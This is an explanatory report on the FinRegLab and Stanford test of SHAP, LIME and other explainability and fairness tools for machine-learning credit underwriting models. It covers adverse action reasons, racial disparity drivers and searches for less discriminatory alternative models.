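# The FinRegLab and Stanford test of explainability and fairness tools for consumer credit models

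## What the study asked and how it was designed

When someone in the United States applies for a credit card, the lender usually feeds the applicant's credit record into an underwriting model, which predicts the applicant's probability of default. For decades, most of these models were logistic regressions with fairly few inputs, or features, and a lender could see from the coefficients how much each feature counted. Some lenders have since moved to machine learning models, which can use hundreds of features and learn the relationships among them from the data. These models tend to predict default better but are much harder to interpret.

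American lenders must by law give reasons when they reject an applicant and avoid unjustified harm to protected groups. Several companies therefore sell diagnostic software that reports which features account for a model's behaviour, and other such tools are free and open source. In April 2022 the non-profit FinRegLab and the Stanford researchers Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess published a test of both commercial and open-source tools on a common set of credit models. They wanted to know whether the output is reliable and useful enough for a lender to meet these legal duties.

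### The team, the companies and the two editions

FinRegLab, founded in 2018, tests new technologies and data for use in finance. Blattner, then an assistant professor of finance, led the study with P-R Stark, FinRegLab's first director of machine learning research. Spiess, an econometrician, was co-investigator. The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures funded the work. Flourish, an investment fund of Pam and Pierre Omidyar, has supported FinRegLab since it began. JPMorgan Chase is a large card lender and has an interest in whether regulators will accept machine learning models. None of the companies under test were funders. An advisory board from about 40 institutions, including banks, technology firms and advocacy groups, discussed the design, and state and federal regulators attended as observers.

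Seven companies with different kinds of products took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Zest AI, for example, sells underwriting software to lenders, SolasAI sells software for reducing discrimination in models, and Arthur and Fiddler monitor models for clients in many industries. Companies could decline tasks that did not suit their products, and some did. The researchers also ran several open-source tools themselves as a benchmark. They published every company's results under a masked label and changed the labels between parts of the study, so nobody can follow a single product through all the tests. Lenders can therefore use the study to learn which kinds of method worked, but not to choose a product.

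The first edition, which FinRegLab (2022) released on 27 April 2022, covered two uses of the tools: explaining why a lender rejected someone, and finding what drives differences in predictions between demographic groups. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), the enlarged edition of July 2023, added a chapter on model risk management, the oversight that bank regulators expect of any model a bank relies on. According to FinRegLab's *Fact Sheet* on the project, the new edition also extended the earlier chapters with further analyses of whether the tools agree with one another. FinRegLab had already listed all three uses in *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021), the groundwork for the study, and Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) promised in a workshop paper of the same name as the 2023 edition that the additions would come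 later in 2022.

### The two duties to applicants

An adverse action notice tells a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, two federal statutes, require lenders to send it, and lenders have similar duties to some people who get credit on worse terms. As of 2022, the rules let lenders choose how to identify the reasons. For instance, a lender could compare the applicant with the average of all applicants or with people who had scored at or just above the passing mark, and the two comparisons could produce different reasons. The lender did not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the regulations discouraged listing more than four reasons.

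A lender produces a notice in two steps. It first identifies the drivers, the features that most raised the applicant's predicted risk, and then translates them into plainer "reason codes", such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The translation loses more detail when the model has hundreds of features than when it has forty. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, reminded lenders that they must validate the accuracy of any technique that only approximates a complex model, but it did not specify how.

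The second duty concerns discrimination. Fair lending law prohibits disparate treatment, which includes feeding race or sex into an underwriting model. It also recognises the doctrine of disparate impact, which bars neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group without sufficient justification. Blattner and colleagues describe a disparate impact claim in three steps. A plaintiff, who may be a consumer or a government agency, first shows that a practice has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. The lender must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. Even if the lender succeeds, the plaintiff can win by showing that another practice would reasonably serve the same need with less harm.

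Suppose a lender screens applicants by income and approves far fewer Black applicants as a result. Income helps to predict default, so the lender can justify using it. But if the debt-to-income ratio would serve the lender about as well and leave a smaller gap in approvals, the lender could be held liable at the third step. Lawyers call such a substitute a less discriminatory alternative, or LDA, and the term can also apply to a whole model.

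Even then, the doctrine had firmer legal support for mortgages than for credit cards. The Supreme Court had confirmed it in 2015 for the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, but had never ruled on it for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers credit cards. Under that act, the doctrine rested on regulations, agency guidance and lower court decisions. Lenders also did not know how far they could go in using the newer techniques. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) observed in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* that regulators had not yet issued guidance on whether credit models should use methods from fairness research. Some of those methods use data on race while building the model, and lenders feared that this would count as disparate treatment. By April 2026, federal regulators were amending the fair lending requirements, according to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing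 Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026).

### Applicants and outcomes

One of the three nationwide credit bureaus supplied half-yearly records from 2009 to 2017 for a representative sample of 50 million people. The researchers drew from it just over 600,000 people who had applied for a new credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. They used about half to train the models and kept the remaining 337,737 for testing.

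The bureau's file does not list applications, so the team counted a card lender's inquiry into someone's record as an application and a new card account within six months as an approval. The data did not show individual accounts, so the team could not check that the new account came from the lender that had made the inquiry. If one bank refused a person and another accepted them, the refusal would be counted as an approval.

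The data included 652 features for each applicant, drawn from the half-year before the application. They covered late payments, balances, the share of available credit in use, the length of the credit history and recent inquiries, with markers for missing and extreme values. The baseline models excluded credit scores, income estimates and geography. The models predicted default within 24 months of opening the card. The team defined default as a severe delinquency or a charge-off (a debt the lender has written off) on any credit card, or any bankruptcy. By that measure, 15.03% of the test applicants with a known outcome defaulted. The rate is high partly because the definition includes delinquencies and charge-offs on cards the applicant already had.

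About a third of the test applicants, 108,015 people, have no known outcome, mostly because lenders had rejected them. Lenders sometimes estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference, but none of the companies that built models did this. They dropped such applicants from training. Their models' predictions for the kind of applicant lenders rejected are therefore extrapolated from applicants lenders accepted.

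The researchers also needed each applicant's race, which they had to infer from name and address. Software first estimated, from a person's name $s$, the probability of belonging to each racial or ethnic group $r$. Bayes' rule then updated the estimate with the census block $g$ where the person lived:

$$\Pr(r \mid g, s) = \frac{\Pr(r \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} \Pr(r' \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r')}$$

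If a person's name is equally likely to belong to a Black or a White person, and their block is home to four times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its White population, the probability that the person is Black rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The team ran this calculation with two name packages and generally assigned a person to a group only if both packages ranked that group first and at least one gave it a probability of 0.8 or more. It relaxed the rule for Black applicants because one of the packages often classified Black people with surnames of European origin, such as Washington, as White.

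The study combined all of this into a single flag that separated Black and Hispanic applicants from non-Hispanic White applicants and left out Asian applicants. Blattner and colleagues chose one flag partly to avoid the open legal question of what a lender should do when a change to the model helps one protected group and hurts another. Their results therefore cannot reveal such cases, and a change that helped Hispanic applicants at the expense of Black applicants could look like an improvement.

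### Ten underwriting models

The researchers built four baseline models, two they called simple and two they called complex. The simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 of the 652 features, chosen by a statistical method called LASSO. The complex models, a larger neural network and XGBoost, used all 652. XGBoost is a widely used algorithm that builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

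Four of the companies contributed six more models, trained on the same data. They included a random forest, an ensemble of four generalised linear models, and two XGBoost models, one of which was constrained so that predicted risk could move in only one direction as a feature's value increased. The smallest company model used 20 features and the largest used 1,306, most of them generated automatically from the original ones.

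| Underwriting model | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |
| Six company models | 20 to 1,306 | 0.844 to 0.871 |

AUC measures how well a model ranks people by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

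The complex models did better than the simple ones, but complexity was not the only difference between them. The complex models had about fifteen times as many features, and the team tuned them with an automated search over 100 combinations of settings, while it set up the simple models by trial and error. The logistic regression is also probably more elaborate than the models lenders were replacing. None of the ten models went through the rounds of revision and fair lending review that a lender would put a model through before using it. Blattner and colleagues warn that their figures for accuracy and disparity may differ from what practitioners are used to. These limitations matter less for the comparison of diagnostic tools, which were applied to the same baseline models, than for any estimate of how unfair real credit models are.

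### SHAP, LIME and permutation importance

Many of the commercial tools build on methods that anyone can download, and three of these methods recur throughout the study. Two of them, SHAP and LIME, were still in use years later, when *Unlocking the Black Box* (2025) applied them to loans from the online marketplace Prosper.

SHAP divides a model's prediction among its features. It borrows from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to split the proceeds of a joint effort among players according to what each contributes. Here the players are features and the proceeds are the prediction. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's average prediction when only the features in the subset $S$ are fixed at this applicant's values and the others vary. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

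$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction in front makes the sum an average over every order in which the features could be added.

Two features can be added in only two orders. For example, a model might predict the risk of default from late payments and credit utilisation, the share of available credit in use. Its average prediction is 15%. Knowing only one applicant's late payments raises the prediction to 25%, knowing only their utilisation raises it to 20%, and knowing both raises it to 40%. Late payments add 10 points if they come first and 20 if they come second, so their Shapley value is the average of the two, 15 points. Utilisation adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so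 its value is 10. The two values add up to 25 points, the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and the average prediction.

In this example, the two features add 10 and 5 points on their own. The remaining 10 points arise only because the applicant has both problems, and SHAP splits them evenly between the two features. A reader of the finished list would not learn that these 10 points came from the combination.

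With 652 features there are 2<sup>652</sup> subsets, far too many to compute, so all SHAP software uses approximations. It also requires a choice of how to average over the features treated as unknown, and which sample of people to use. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary of the project's findings, suggests that such choices may explain why many SHAP-based tools performed well and some did not.

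Another method, LIME, explains a single prediction by generating many artificial applicants similar to the real one and running the complex model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving the most weight to the artificial applicants most like the real one. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. This works to the extent that the complex model is close to linear around that applicant. LIME reports how well the linear model fits, so a user can see when the approximation is poor.

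Permutation importance describes a model as a whole. It shuffles one feature's values among all the people in the test data and measures how much accuracy the model loses. The shuffled values are realistic because they come from real records, but the method has trouble with features that duplicate each other. If a model uses both 60-day and 90-day late payments, shuffling one may reduce accuracy only slightly because the other still provides most of the same information, so both can look unimportant.

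### Judging an explanation without the right answer

Nobody knows the true reasons for each prediction made by a model with hundreds of overlapping features, so a tool's explanations are hard to check. The team could have used artificial data with known reasons, but it preferred real credit records and had to test the tools indirectly. It judged them by three criteria.

Fidelity is how reliably a tool identifies the features that matter to the model's behaviour. Suppose a tool names four drivers of a rejection. The researchers can change those four features in the applicant's favour, rerun the model and measure how far the predicted risk falls. The size of the fall means little by itself, so they compare it with the falls produced by similar changes to other tools' drivers and to four random features. Beating random features is easy when most of the 652 features hardly matter individually.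 A harder test replaces each driver with the feature most closely correlated with it. A tool passes only if changing its own drivers moves the prediction more than changing the correlated features does.

The team used SHAP values to decide which direction of change counts as favourable for the random and correlated features, so the benchmark is not fully independent of SHAP, one of the methods under test. The comparisons are also purely relative, showing only whether one tool performs better than another or better than chance. Blattner and colleagues state that these results cannot confirm that any tool found the features that mattered most.

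Consistency is how far different tools identify the same drivers, or one tool identifies the same drivers across models. Its value depends on fidelity, since agreement between two tools is reassuring if both are reliable but would be a bad sign if one picked features at random. Agreement across models is even less clearly a good sign, because two models can reach similar predictions through different patterns in the data, and a good tool should then identify different drivers for each.

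A tool is usable if its output helps the recipient do what the regulation intends, so the test of usability changes with the regulation. For disparate impact, the team asked whether the output helps a lender build a fairer model. For rejections, the team asked whether a tool could show the applicant a feasible way to gain approval within a year. No law required lenders to offer that, so here the team held the tools to a higher standard than the rules did.

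The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide the names of certain features from the companies. The companies knew what type of quantity each feature was and how it could change over time, but they could not apply an experienced credit analyst's judgement to a feature whose name they did not know. Nobody could translate the drivers into the reason codes that consumers receive, so the study tests only the first step in producing an adverse action notice, which is identifying the drivers.

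The study also tests only explanations that a separate tool produces for a finished model. Some specialists argue that lenders should instead use inherently interpretable models, which need no such tool. One of the company models, with 20 features, was meant to be more transparent, but the researchers used it only as another model for the diagnostic tools to explain. They did not examine whether a lender would be better off with such a model than with XGBoost and a good diagnostic tool.

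## Can the tools say why an applicant was rejected?

The study's models had never been used for real lending decisions, so FinRegLab had to define which applicants counted as rejected. It chose those whose predicted risk of default exceeded 10%. Under the baseline XGBoost model, the approved applicants had an average predicted risk of about 3%. The researchers drew 3,000 people at random from the XGBoost model's rejections and used the tools to identify four drivers of each rejection, about as many reasons as an adverse action notice lists. They used the same 3,000 people for every underwriting model, although another model might have scored some of them below 10%.

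Five companies supplied drivers, and the researchers ran four open-source tools. Six of the nine tools used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, and three used LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the applicant. The tools also differed in how they used importance values to choose four drivers. Four SHAP tools ranked features by raw value, so they named the features that raised the applicant's predicted risk the most. The other two SHAP tools ranked by absolute value, which gives equal weight to features that lowered the risk. Two LIME tools ranked by absolute value and one by raw value.

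### The nearest neighbour test

If four features explain a rejection, the model should also reject other people with the same values on those features. For each rejected applicant, the researchers searched the data for the person with the closest values on those four features. They checked whether the model put this neighbour's risk above or below 10%. A neighbour below 10% would have got the card despite sharing all four supposed reasons, so something else must have contributed to the rejection. As a benchmark, the researchers repeated the search with four randomly chosen features.

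The complex models would have accepted 4% of the neighbours matched on raw SHAP drivers, 28% of those matched on LIME drivers and 33% of those matched on random features. The four raw SHAP tools had similar results, with the worst at 6%. The difference between raw SHAP and the other two methods was smaller with the logistic regression, which would have accepted 9% for raw SHAP, 18% for LIME and 27% for random features.

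A tool can pass this test without naming the features the model relies on. Suppose the model uses 90-day late payments but the tool names 60-day late payments. People who match on one will usually match on the other, so the model will reject the neighbours anyway. A low acceptance rate is therefore good evidence that the drivers identify a kind of applicant the model rejects, but weaker evidence that the model used those particular features.

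### The perturbation test

The perturbation test addresses this weakness by altering the applicant's record. The researchers changed the four drivers in the applicant's favour, within the range found in the data, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They compared this with the falls from changing random features and from changing features closely correlated with the drivers. They also recorded how often the risk dropped below 10%. A tool that had wrongly identified 60-day late payments as a driver should fail the comparison with correlated features.

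| | Complex models: neighbours accepted | Complex models: change in predicted risk | Logistic regression: neighbours accepted | Logistic regression: change in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw SHAP | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random features | 33% | 0 points | 27% | +1 point |

On the complex models, the raw SHAP drivers beat both the random and the correlated features in every comparison. LIME drivers beat random features in only 56% of comparisons, and changing the LIME drivers raised the predicted risk slightly on average. That can happen because the main version of the test made as many changes as possible, including unfavourable ones, such as changing a feature already at its best value. FinRegLab also ran a version that skipped unfavourable changes, with similar results.

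Even for raw SHAP, the effect was small. Changing the four drivers brought only 13% of the rejected applicants below the cut-off on average, and 15% with the best tool. Some applicants started far above the 10% cut-off. The complex models also have hundreds of overlapping features, so if one measure of late payments improves but the related ones stay bad, the model still rates the applicant as risky. The neighbour test gives a stronger result partly because real people who match on four features tend to match on the related ones too.

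With the logistic regression, LIME did better than raw SHAP in the perturbation test. Changing the drivers LIME identified brought 16% of applicants below the cut-off, against 9% for raw SHAP. FinRegLab suggests this is because LIME relies on linear approximation, which suits this type of model. But LIME did worse than raw SHAP on the same model in the neighbour test, so which tool does better can depend on the test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that several published measures of whether an explanation reflects a model's behaviour can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The paper argues that anyone choosing a measure has to justify the choice by the explanation's purpose. The choice matters less for the complex models, because raw SHAP came out ahead in both of FinRegLab's tests.

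### Raw and absolute rankings

Ranking features by absolute value is a strange way to explain a rejection, because it can include features that helped the applicant. Suppose the average predicted risk is 15% and one applicant's is 24%. Recent inquiries raise this applicant's risk by 6 points, high utilisation by 5, a late payment by 4 and a short card history by 3. A long record of on-time mortgage payments lowers it by 9. The top four features in a raw ranking are the four that raised the risk. An absolute ranking puts the mortgage record first and drops the short card history from the top four, so the lender would cite the applicant's greatest strength as the main reason for the rejection. A tool that ranks features this way will also tend to fail the tests, because the model often approves people with an equally good mortgage record, and an excellent record leaves little to improve.

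The ranking could therefore explain some of LIME's poor results, since two of the three LIME tools used absolute values. The SHAP results give an idea of how much. FinRegLab's averages for the complex models imply that about 19% of neighbours were acceptable to the model when the drivers came from absolute SHAP rankings. That is 15 points lower than with raw SHAP, a drop equal to more than half of the 24-point gap between raw SHAP and LIME.

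But the ranking does not explain the whole gap between LIME and SHAP. Even the best LIME tool had 20% of its neighbours accepted, so the LIME tool that ranked features by raw value, the sensible way, had at least 20%. No SHAP tool that ranked by raw value had more than 6%, which leaves a gap of at least 14 percentage points. This comparison rests on a single open-source LIME tool, which might have done better with other settings. Still, it suggests that LIME itself is weak on complex models, where a linear approximation misses more. A lender whose SHAP tool ranks by absolute value could fix much of the problem by ranking by raw value instead, but that change probably would not fix much for a lender using LIME on a model with 652 features.

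### Whether the tools agree

Two lenders with identical models could give the same applicant different reasons for rejection if they used different tools. On the complex models, two raw SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four drivers, while two LIME tools shared only 0.3. Agreement was higher for the logistic regression, at 2.4 for SHAP and 1.1 for LIME, partly because that model has only 44 features.

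Some of the disagreement is trivial. One tool might identify the change in all outstanding balances and another the change in store card balances, but a notice could describe both in the same words. FinRegLab therefore sorted the features into 14 categories of information, such as credit limit, utilisation or severe delinquency, and counted agreement again. By this count, the raw SHAP tools agreed on 2.3 of four drivers and the LIME tools on 1.5.

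Coarser categories raise agreement even between bad tools, so these gains are weak evidence of the tools' quality. When the researchers grouped features only by loan product, which left four categories, the average pair of tools agreed on 3.5 of four drivers. That is more than the 3.1 for pairs of raw SHAP tools, even though most pairs in the 3.5 average included at least one of the weaker tools.

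The correlations between the named features are more informative because the researchers also computed them for random pairs. On a scale from 0 to 100, drivers in the same position on the lists from two raw SHAP tools had an average correlation of 45. The average was 17 for random pairs of features and 13 for drivers from two LIME tools. The results of good tools therefore often contain different but related features, while features from two LIME tools are no more related than random pairs. Even with the features grouped into 14 categories, though, nearly half of the reasons from two good tools differed.

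Some of this may come from the choice of comparison group rather than from error. A Shapley value compares the applicant with other people, and the rules let lenders choose which people. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records from their own default formula, so they could check explanations against the truth, which FinRegLab could not do. They first compared each declined applicant with a random sample of people who had narrowly passed, and then with the people in that group who most resembled the applicant. The switch changed the leading reason for 32% of declined applicants, while replacing the fitted model with the true formula changed it for only about 7%.

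The researchers picked out an extreme case, an applicant who had an account more than 90 days late and was using 53% of the available credit. The random sample of people who had just passed also used 53% on average, but only about half of them had any late payments, so delinquency was the leading reason. The more similar people had all been late with a payment but used only 27% of their credit. When the applicant was compared with them, revolving credit became the leading reason and delinquency fell to second. Each explanation is correct for its comparison group, so two SHAP tools that use different groups could disagree without either being wrong.

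### From drivers to the reasons consumers read

All of these results concern features inside a model. The study did not test the reason codes that consumers read, in part because the credit bureau had masked some of the feature names. The grouping exercise comes closest to such a test, but it sorted features that the tools had already picked. A lender could instead group the features first and then calculate the importance of each group. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the Shapley value of a group does not in general equal the sum of its members' values, so the two procedures can give different answers. A group's value also does not show which member to put in the notice. For example, a large value for revolving credit could reflect a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation.

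Zest AI, which took part in the study, has since tested grouped reasons. Its *Model Explainability* (2025) describes replacing an applicant's values for all the features behind a stated reason, such as recent delinquencies, with those of approved borrowers. The company counts the reason as valid if the risk score improves and the reason drops out of the applicant's list of principal reasons. On one of the company's own underwriting models, scores improved by 15% to 53% on average, depending on the reason, and the reasons fell by 5 to 16 places.

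Zest AI sells Shapley-based explanations, and its test is easier to pass than FinRegLab's. Zest AI reports no comparison with random or closely correlated groups of features, and replacing a rejected applicant's values with those of approved borrowers would improve the score for many groups of features. The drop in rank is also partly circular, because the method under test produces both the old and the new ranking. The results show that the stated reasons were related to the score, but not that they were the principal reasons.

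When features interact, people can disagree about which reasons for a rejection are the principal ones. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that groups features into factors and ranks the factors by Shapley value. In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 units, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 units and inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 units evenly between history and utilisation, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation alone would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either listed factor. If the utilisation figure were a mistake in the credit file, the notice would not alert the applicant to check it.

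Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example but fail in others. If a model applies the same penalty whether one or both of two factors are bad, and an applicant has both, correcting just one changes nothing, so neither would appear on the list. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement rule. Their example shows that even an exact Shapley calculation can leave out the most useful thing to tell an applicant, and comparing SHAP with LIME would not reveal this problem.

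### Paths to approval

FinRegLab also asked the companies to find a realistic way for each of the 3,000 applicants to gain approval within a year, preferably with no more than four changes. The researchers told the companies which features can change in a year, in which direction, and typically by how much. Some companies took the most important changeable features and tried larger and larger changes until the model approved the applicant. Others used algorithms that search for the smallest set of changes sufficient for approval.

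The researchers then entered the proposed changes and ran the models again. Under the logistic regression, 80% of applicants crossed the cut-off, with an average of 8 changes each. Under XGBoost, 36% did, with an average of 62 changes. One tool raised both XGBoost averages by proposing 235 changes per applicant and getting 98% of applicants across the cut-off. The published averages imply that the other three tools proposed about four changes each and succeeded for only about 15% of applicants. Nobody could follow a list of 235 changes, so the 15% is a better guide to how many applicants the tools could have helped.

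With the logistic regression, one tool got every applicant approved with four changes each, but 52% of its changes were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data. The comparison between the models is also not quite fair, because a 10% cut-off can be more lenient under one model than under another, and the researchers had used XGBoost to select the rejected applicants. The sample included people far above the cut-off, who may have no realistic path to approval, and FinRegLab did not report separate results for those who had only just missed it.

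The paths had little to do with the reasons for rejection. Under XGBoost, for 37% of applicants, the path a company proposed included none of the four drivers that company had named. When two companies proposed paths for the same applicant, the paths had nothing in common 88% of the time. The companies also lacked information on which features change together. For example, paying off a credit card with a personal loan lowers one balance but raises another, so the net gain could be much smaller than the model predicts for the first change alone. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) also says that, in general, such advice can be invalid if it ignores cause and effect, and that people may be unable to make several changes at once even if each is possible alone.

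FinRegLab warns against treating these results as an argument against complex models. In its view, a simple model has a related problem, because its few features omit many of the things a person could do to become more creditworthy.

Later work on public data found that accurate attribution often gives applicants nothing they can use. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024) used three lending datasets to work out every change each applicant could make to a single feature, subject to basic constraints such as age never decreasing. They call a feature responsive if at least one of these changes would turn the rejection into an approval. In a dataset on home equity credit lines, 82% of the four-feature SHAP explanations for an XGBoost model contained no responsive feature, as did 93% of the LIME explanations. Removing features that people cannot change lowered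 the SHAP figure only to 80%.

Choosing better features could have solved only part of this problem. In the same dataset, 53% of the people the XGBoost model rejected could not have gained approval by any permitted change, and another 22% would have had to change several features at once. The results vary a good deal between datasets. In a much larger one, 43% of SHAP explanations for XGBoost had no responsive feature, and only about 12% of rejected applicants had no permitted change that would have gained them approval.

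A notice that cites a responsive feature can still mislead if it does not say how far to change it. Cheon and colleagues describe an applicant who was using 99% of the available credit. The model would have approved the applicant at 66%, rejected them at 55% and approved them again at 50%. A notice citing high utilisation would be accurate, but an applicant who acted on it could pay off more debt than necessary and still be rejected.

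Lenders could also address the problem while building the model. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites several methods that train a model so that rejected applicants have a feasible way to reverse the decision. But it finds little work that both adapts these methods to credit scoring and examines how they would affect a lender's risk and profits.

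## Can the tools explain racial disparities and help find fairer models?

An underwriting model that uses no data on race can still lead a lender to approve one racial group far less often than another. FinRegLab measured such disparities mainly in two ways. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is the approval rate of minority applicants (here Black and Hispanic) divided by that of White applicants, so 1 means parity. Many lenders use 0.8 as a benchmark, and some aim for 0.9. The standardized mean difference (SMD) is the gap between the groups' average predicted risks divided by the standard deviation of all predictions, so it doesn't require an approval cut-off. An SMD of 0 means parity, and values around 0.2 usually count as acceptable.

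To calculate the AIR, FinRegLab gave each model the cut-off at which approved applicants had an average predicted risk of 5%.

| Underwriting model | AUC | AIR | SMD | Gap in average predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.820 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 10 points |
| Small neural network | 0.802 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 9 points |
| XGBoost | 0.871 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 12 points |
| Larger neural network | 0.860 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 10 points |
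| Six company models | 0.844 to 0.871 | 0.68 to 0.73 | 0.56 to 0.58 | 10 to 12 points |

Only the larger neural network reached 0.8. FinRegLab expects smaller gaps in models that have gone through fair lending review. Some of the gap also reflects differences in recorded default rates. Among test applicants with a known outcome, 22% of minority applicants defaulted, compared with 13% of the others. Advocacy groups argue that these rates are partly a result of discrimination, because lenders have charged minority borrowers more, which makes their loans harder to repay.

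FinRegLab concludes that the complex models were more accurate and less unequal than most of the simple ones. The gain in accuracy is clear, but the gain in fairness depends on the metric. XGBoost has a higher AIR than the logistic regression but the same SMD, and its gap in average predicted risk is larger. One of the simpler company models also did about as well as some complex models on both accuracy and fairness. The results are good evidence that a complex model need not be more unequal, but weaker evidence that complexity itself reduces disparities. FinRegLab suggests it might, because a model with few features may rely heavily on some that are correlated with race, while a model with hundreds can draw similar information from features less correlated with race.

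### Finding the drivers of a disparity

A feature contributes to a disparity if the model relies on it and its values differ between the groups. SHAP offers a direct way to combine the two conditions. A tool calculates each feature's average Shapley value among minority applicants, $\bar\phi_{i,M}$, and among White applicants, $\bar\phi_{i,W}$. Since Shapley values add up to an applicant's distance from the average prediction, the differences between these two averages add up to the gap between the groups' average predicted risks:

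$$\bar f_M - \bar f_W = \sum_i \left(\bar\phi_{i,M} - \bar\phi_{i,W}\right)$$

If credit utilisation adds 4 points to the predicted risk of the average minority applicant and 1 point to that of the average White applicant, it accounts for 3 points of the gap.

The study compared eleven methods, each used to identify ten drivers of a model's disparities. Six used SHAP in some form, and two used LIME or permutation importance. The other three did not take into account how important a feature was to the model. One of them selected the features that best predict race, even though these may have no effect on credit decisions. The other two used a version of "leave-one-out" analysis, which neutralises one feature at a time and recalculates the disparity without retraining the model. One left out everyone whose value lay outside the middle half of the data, and the other replaced those values with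 the average.

FinRegLab first tested the drivers by reweighting the data. If a tool identified bankruptcies as a driver, for example, the researchers added White applicants to the sample until bankruptcies were about equally common in both groups, then recalculated the AIR of the unchanged model. They compared the improvement with that from equalising randomly chosen features. They also ran a perturbation test, like the one for rejections, changing all ten drivers in the direction expected to favour minority applicants.

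| Method | Top driver beat a random feature (AIR) | Average gain in AIR | Perturbation reduced SMD | Perturbation improved AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 98% | 0.17 | 86% | 41% |
| LIME or permutation importance | 88% | 0.17 | 88% | 38% |
| No feature importance | 19% | 0.06 | 46% | 17% |

FinRegLab writes that the methods that don't use feature importance beat the random benchmark half the time, but its table shows 19% for the top driver and 38% for the top three together. Using feature importance at all mattered much more than the choice between SHAP and the alternatives. Even LIME did well here, although it did badly at explaining individual rejections from complex models.

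The reweighting test is easy to pass for the same reason as the nearest neighbour test. White applicants with bankruptcies also tend to have late payments and high balances, so adding them to the sample makes the groups more alike in many ways. With the logistic regression, equalising the top driver raised the AIR by 0.18 on average, but equalising a random feature raised it by 0.14. The difference was larger with XGBoost, where the increases were 0.12 and 0.04. Passing the test shows that the driver is associated with a financial profile more common in one group, but the model may be responding to another part of that profile.

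The perturbation test changes only the drivers, and its results for complex models were poor. With XGBoost, the average SMD fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. Only 4% of the responses improved the AIR at a 10% cut-off, and the average AIR worsened from 0.63 to 0.51. With the logistic regression, the average AIR rose from 0.57 to 0.84. One likely reason is that in XGBoost the same change can lower one applicant's predicted risk and raise another's. A lender with a complex model therefore cannot assume that acting on a list of drivers will narrow the gap in approvals.

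The tools that did best in the fidelity tests also tended to agree with one another. On average, two of them shared 7.7 of their ten drivers on the simple models and 5.7 on the complex ones. The result on the complex models is arguably the stronger agreement, because two tools picking ten features at random would share only about 0.15 of them there, out of 652 features, compared with 2.3 on the simple models, out of 44. The worst tools shared fewer than one driver on either type of model. But the high averages come from only three pairs of tools, and using SHAP did not guarantee high agreement. Across all pairs of SHAP-based methods, the average on complex models was 2.1 of ten.

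### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A correct list of the drivers of a disparity is useful to a lender mainly as a step towards a fairer model. FinRegLab asked the companies to propose less discriminatory alternatives (LDAs) to the baseline models, and five did. Blattner and colleagues had counted four companies in the workshop paper drawn from the first edition.

Two companies recommended dropping the main drivers of disparity and retraining the model. Another kept all the features but changed how much each applicant counted in training, giving less weight to minority applicants who had defaulted. The remaining methods automated the search. The researchers built one of these themselves, using joint optimisation. An ordinary training algorithm looks for the model settings $\theta$ that minimise the prediction error $L(\theta)$. Theirs added a penalty for disparity:

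$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta) + \lambda\, D(\theta)$$

Here $D$ is a version of the SMD, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of fairness relative to accuracy. Raising $\lambda$ step by step produces a range of models, from the most accurate to the most equal. One company combined this approach with adversarial debiasing, in which a second model predicts applicants' race from the credit model's outputs, and training penalises the credit model when those predictions are accurate. Another company's software tested many combinations of features and model settings without using race. A separate team could then compare the finished models for accuracy and fairness.

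With XGBoost, one of the two feature-dropping proposals reduced disparities but also greatly reduced accuracy, and the other reduced accuracy without reducing disparities. Changing the training weights did almost nothing, perhaps because the company had supplied only four distinct weights. All three automated methods reduced disparities, raising the AIR by about 10 percentage points while lowering AUC by about 2.5 points.

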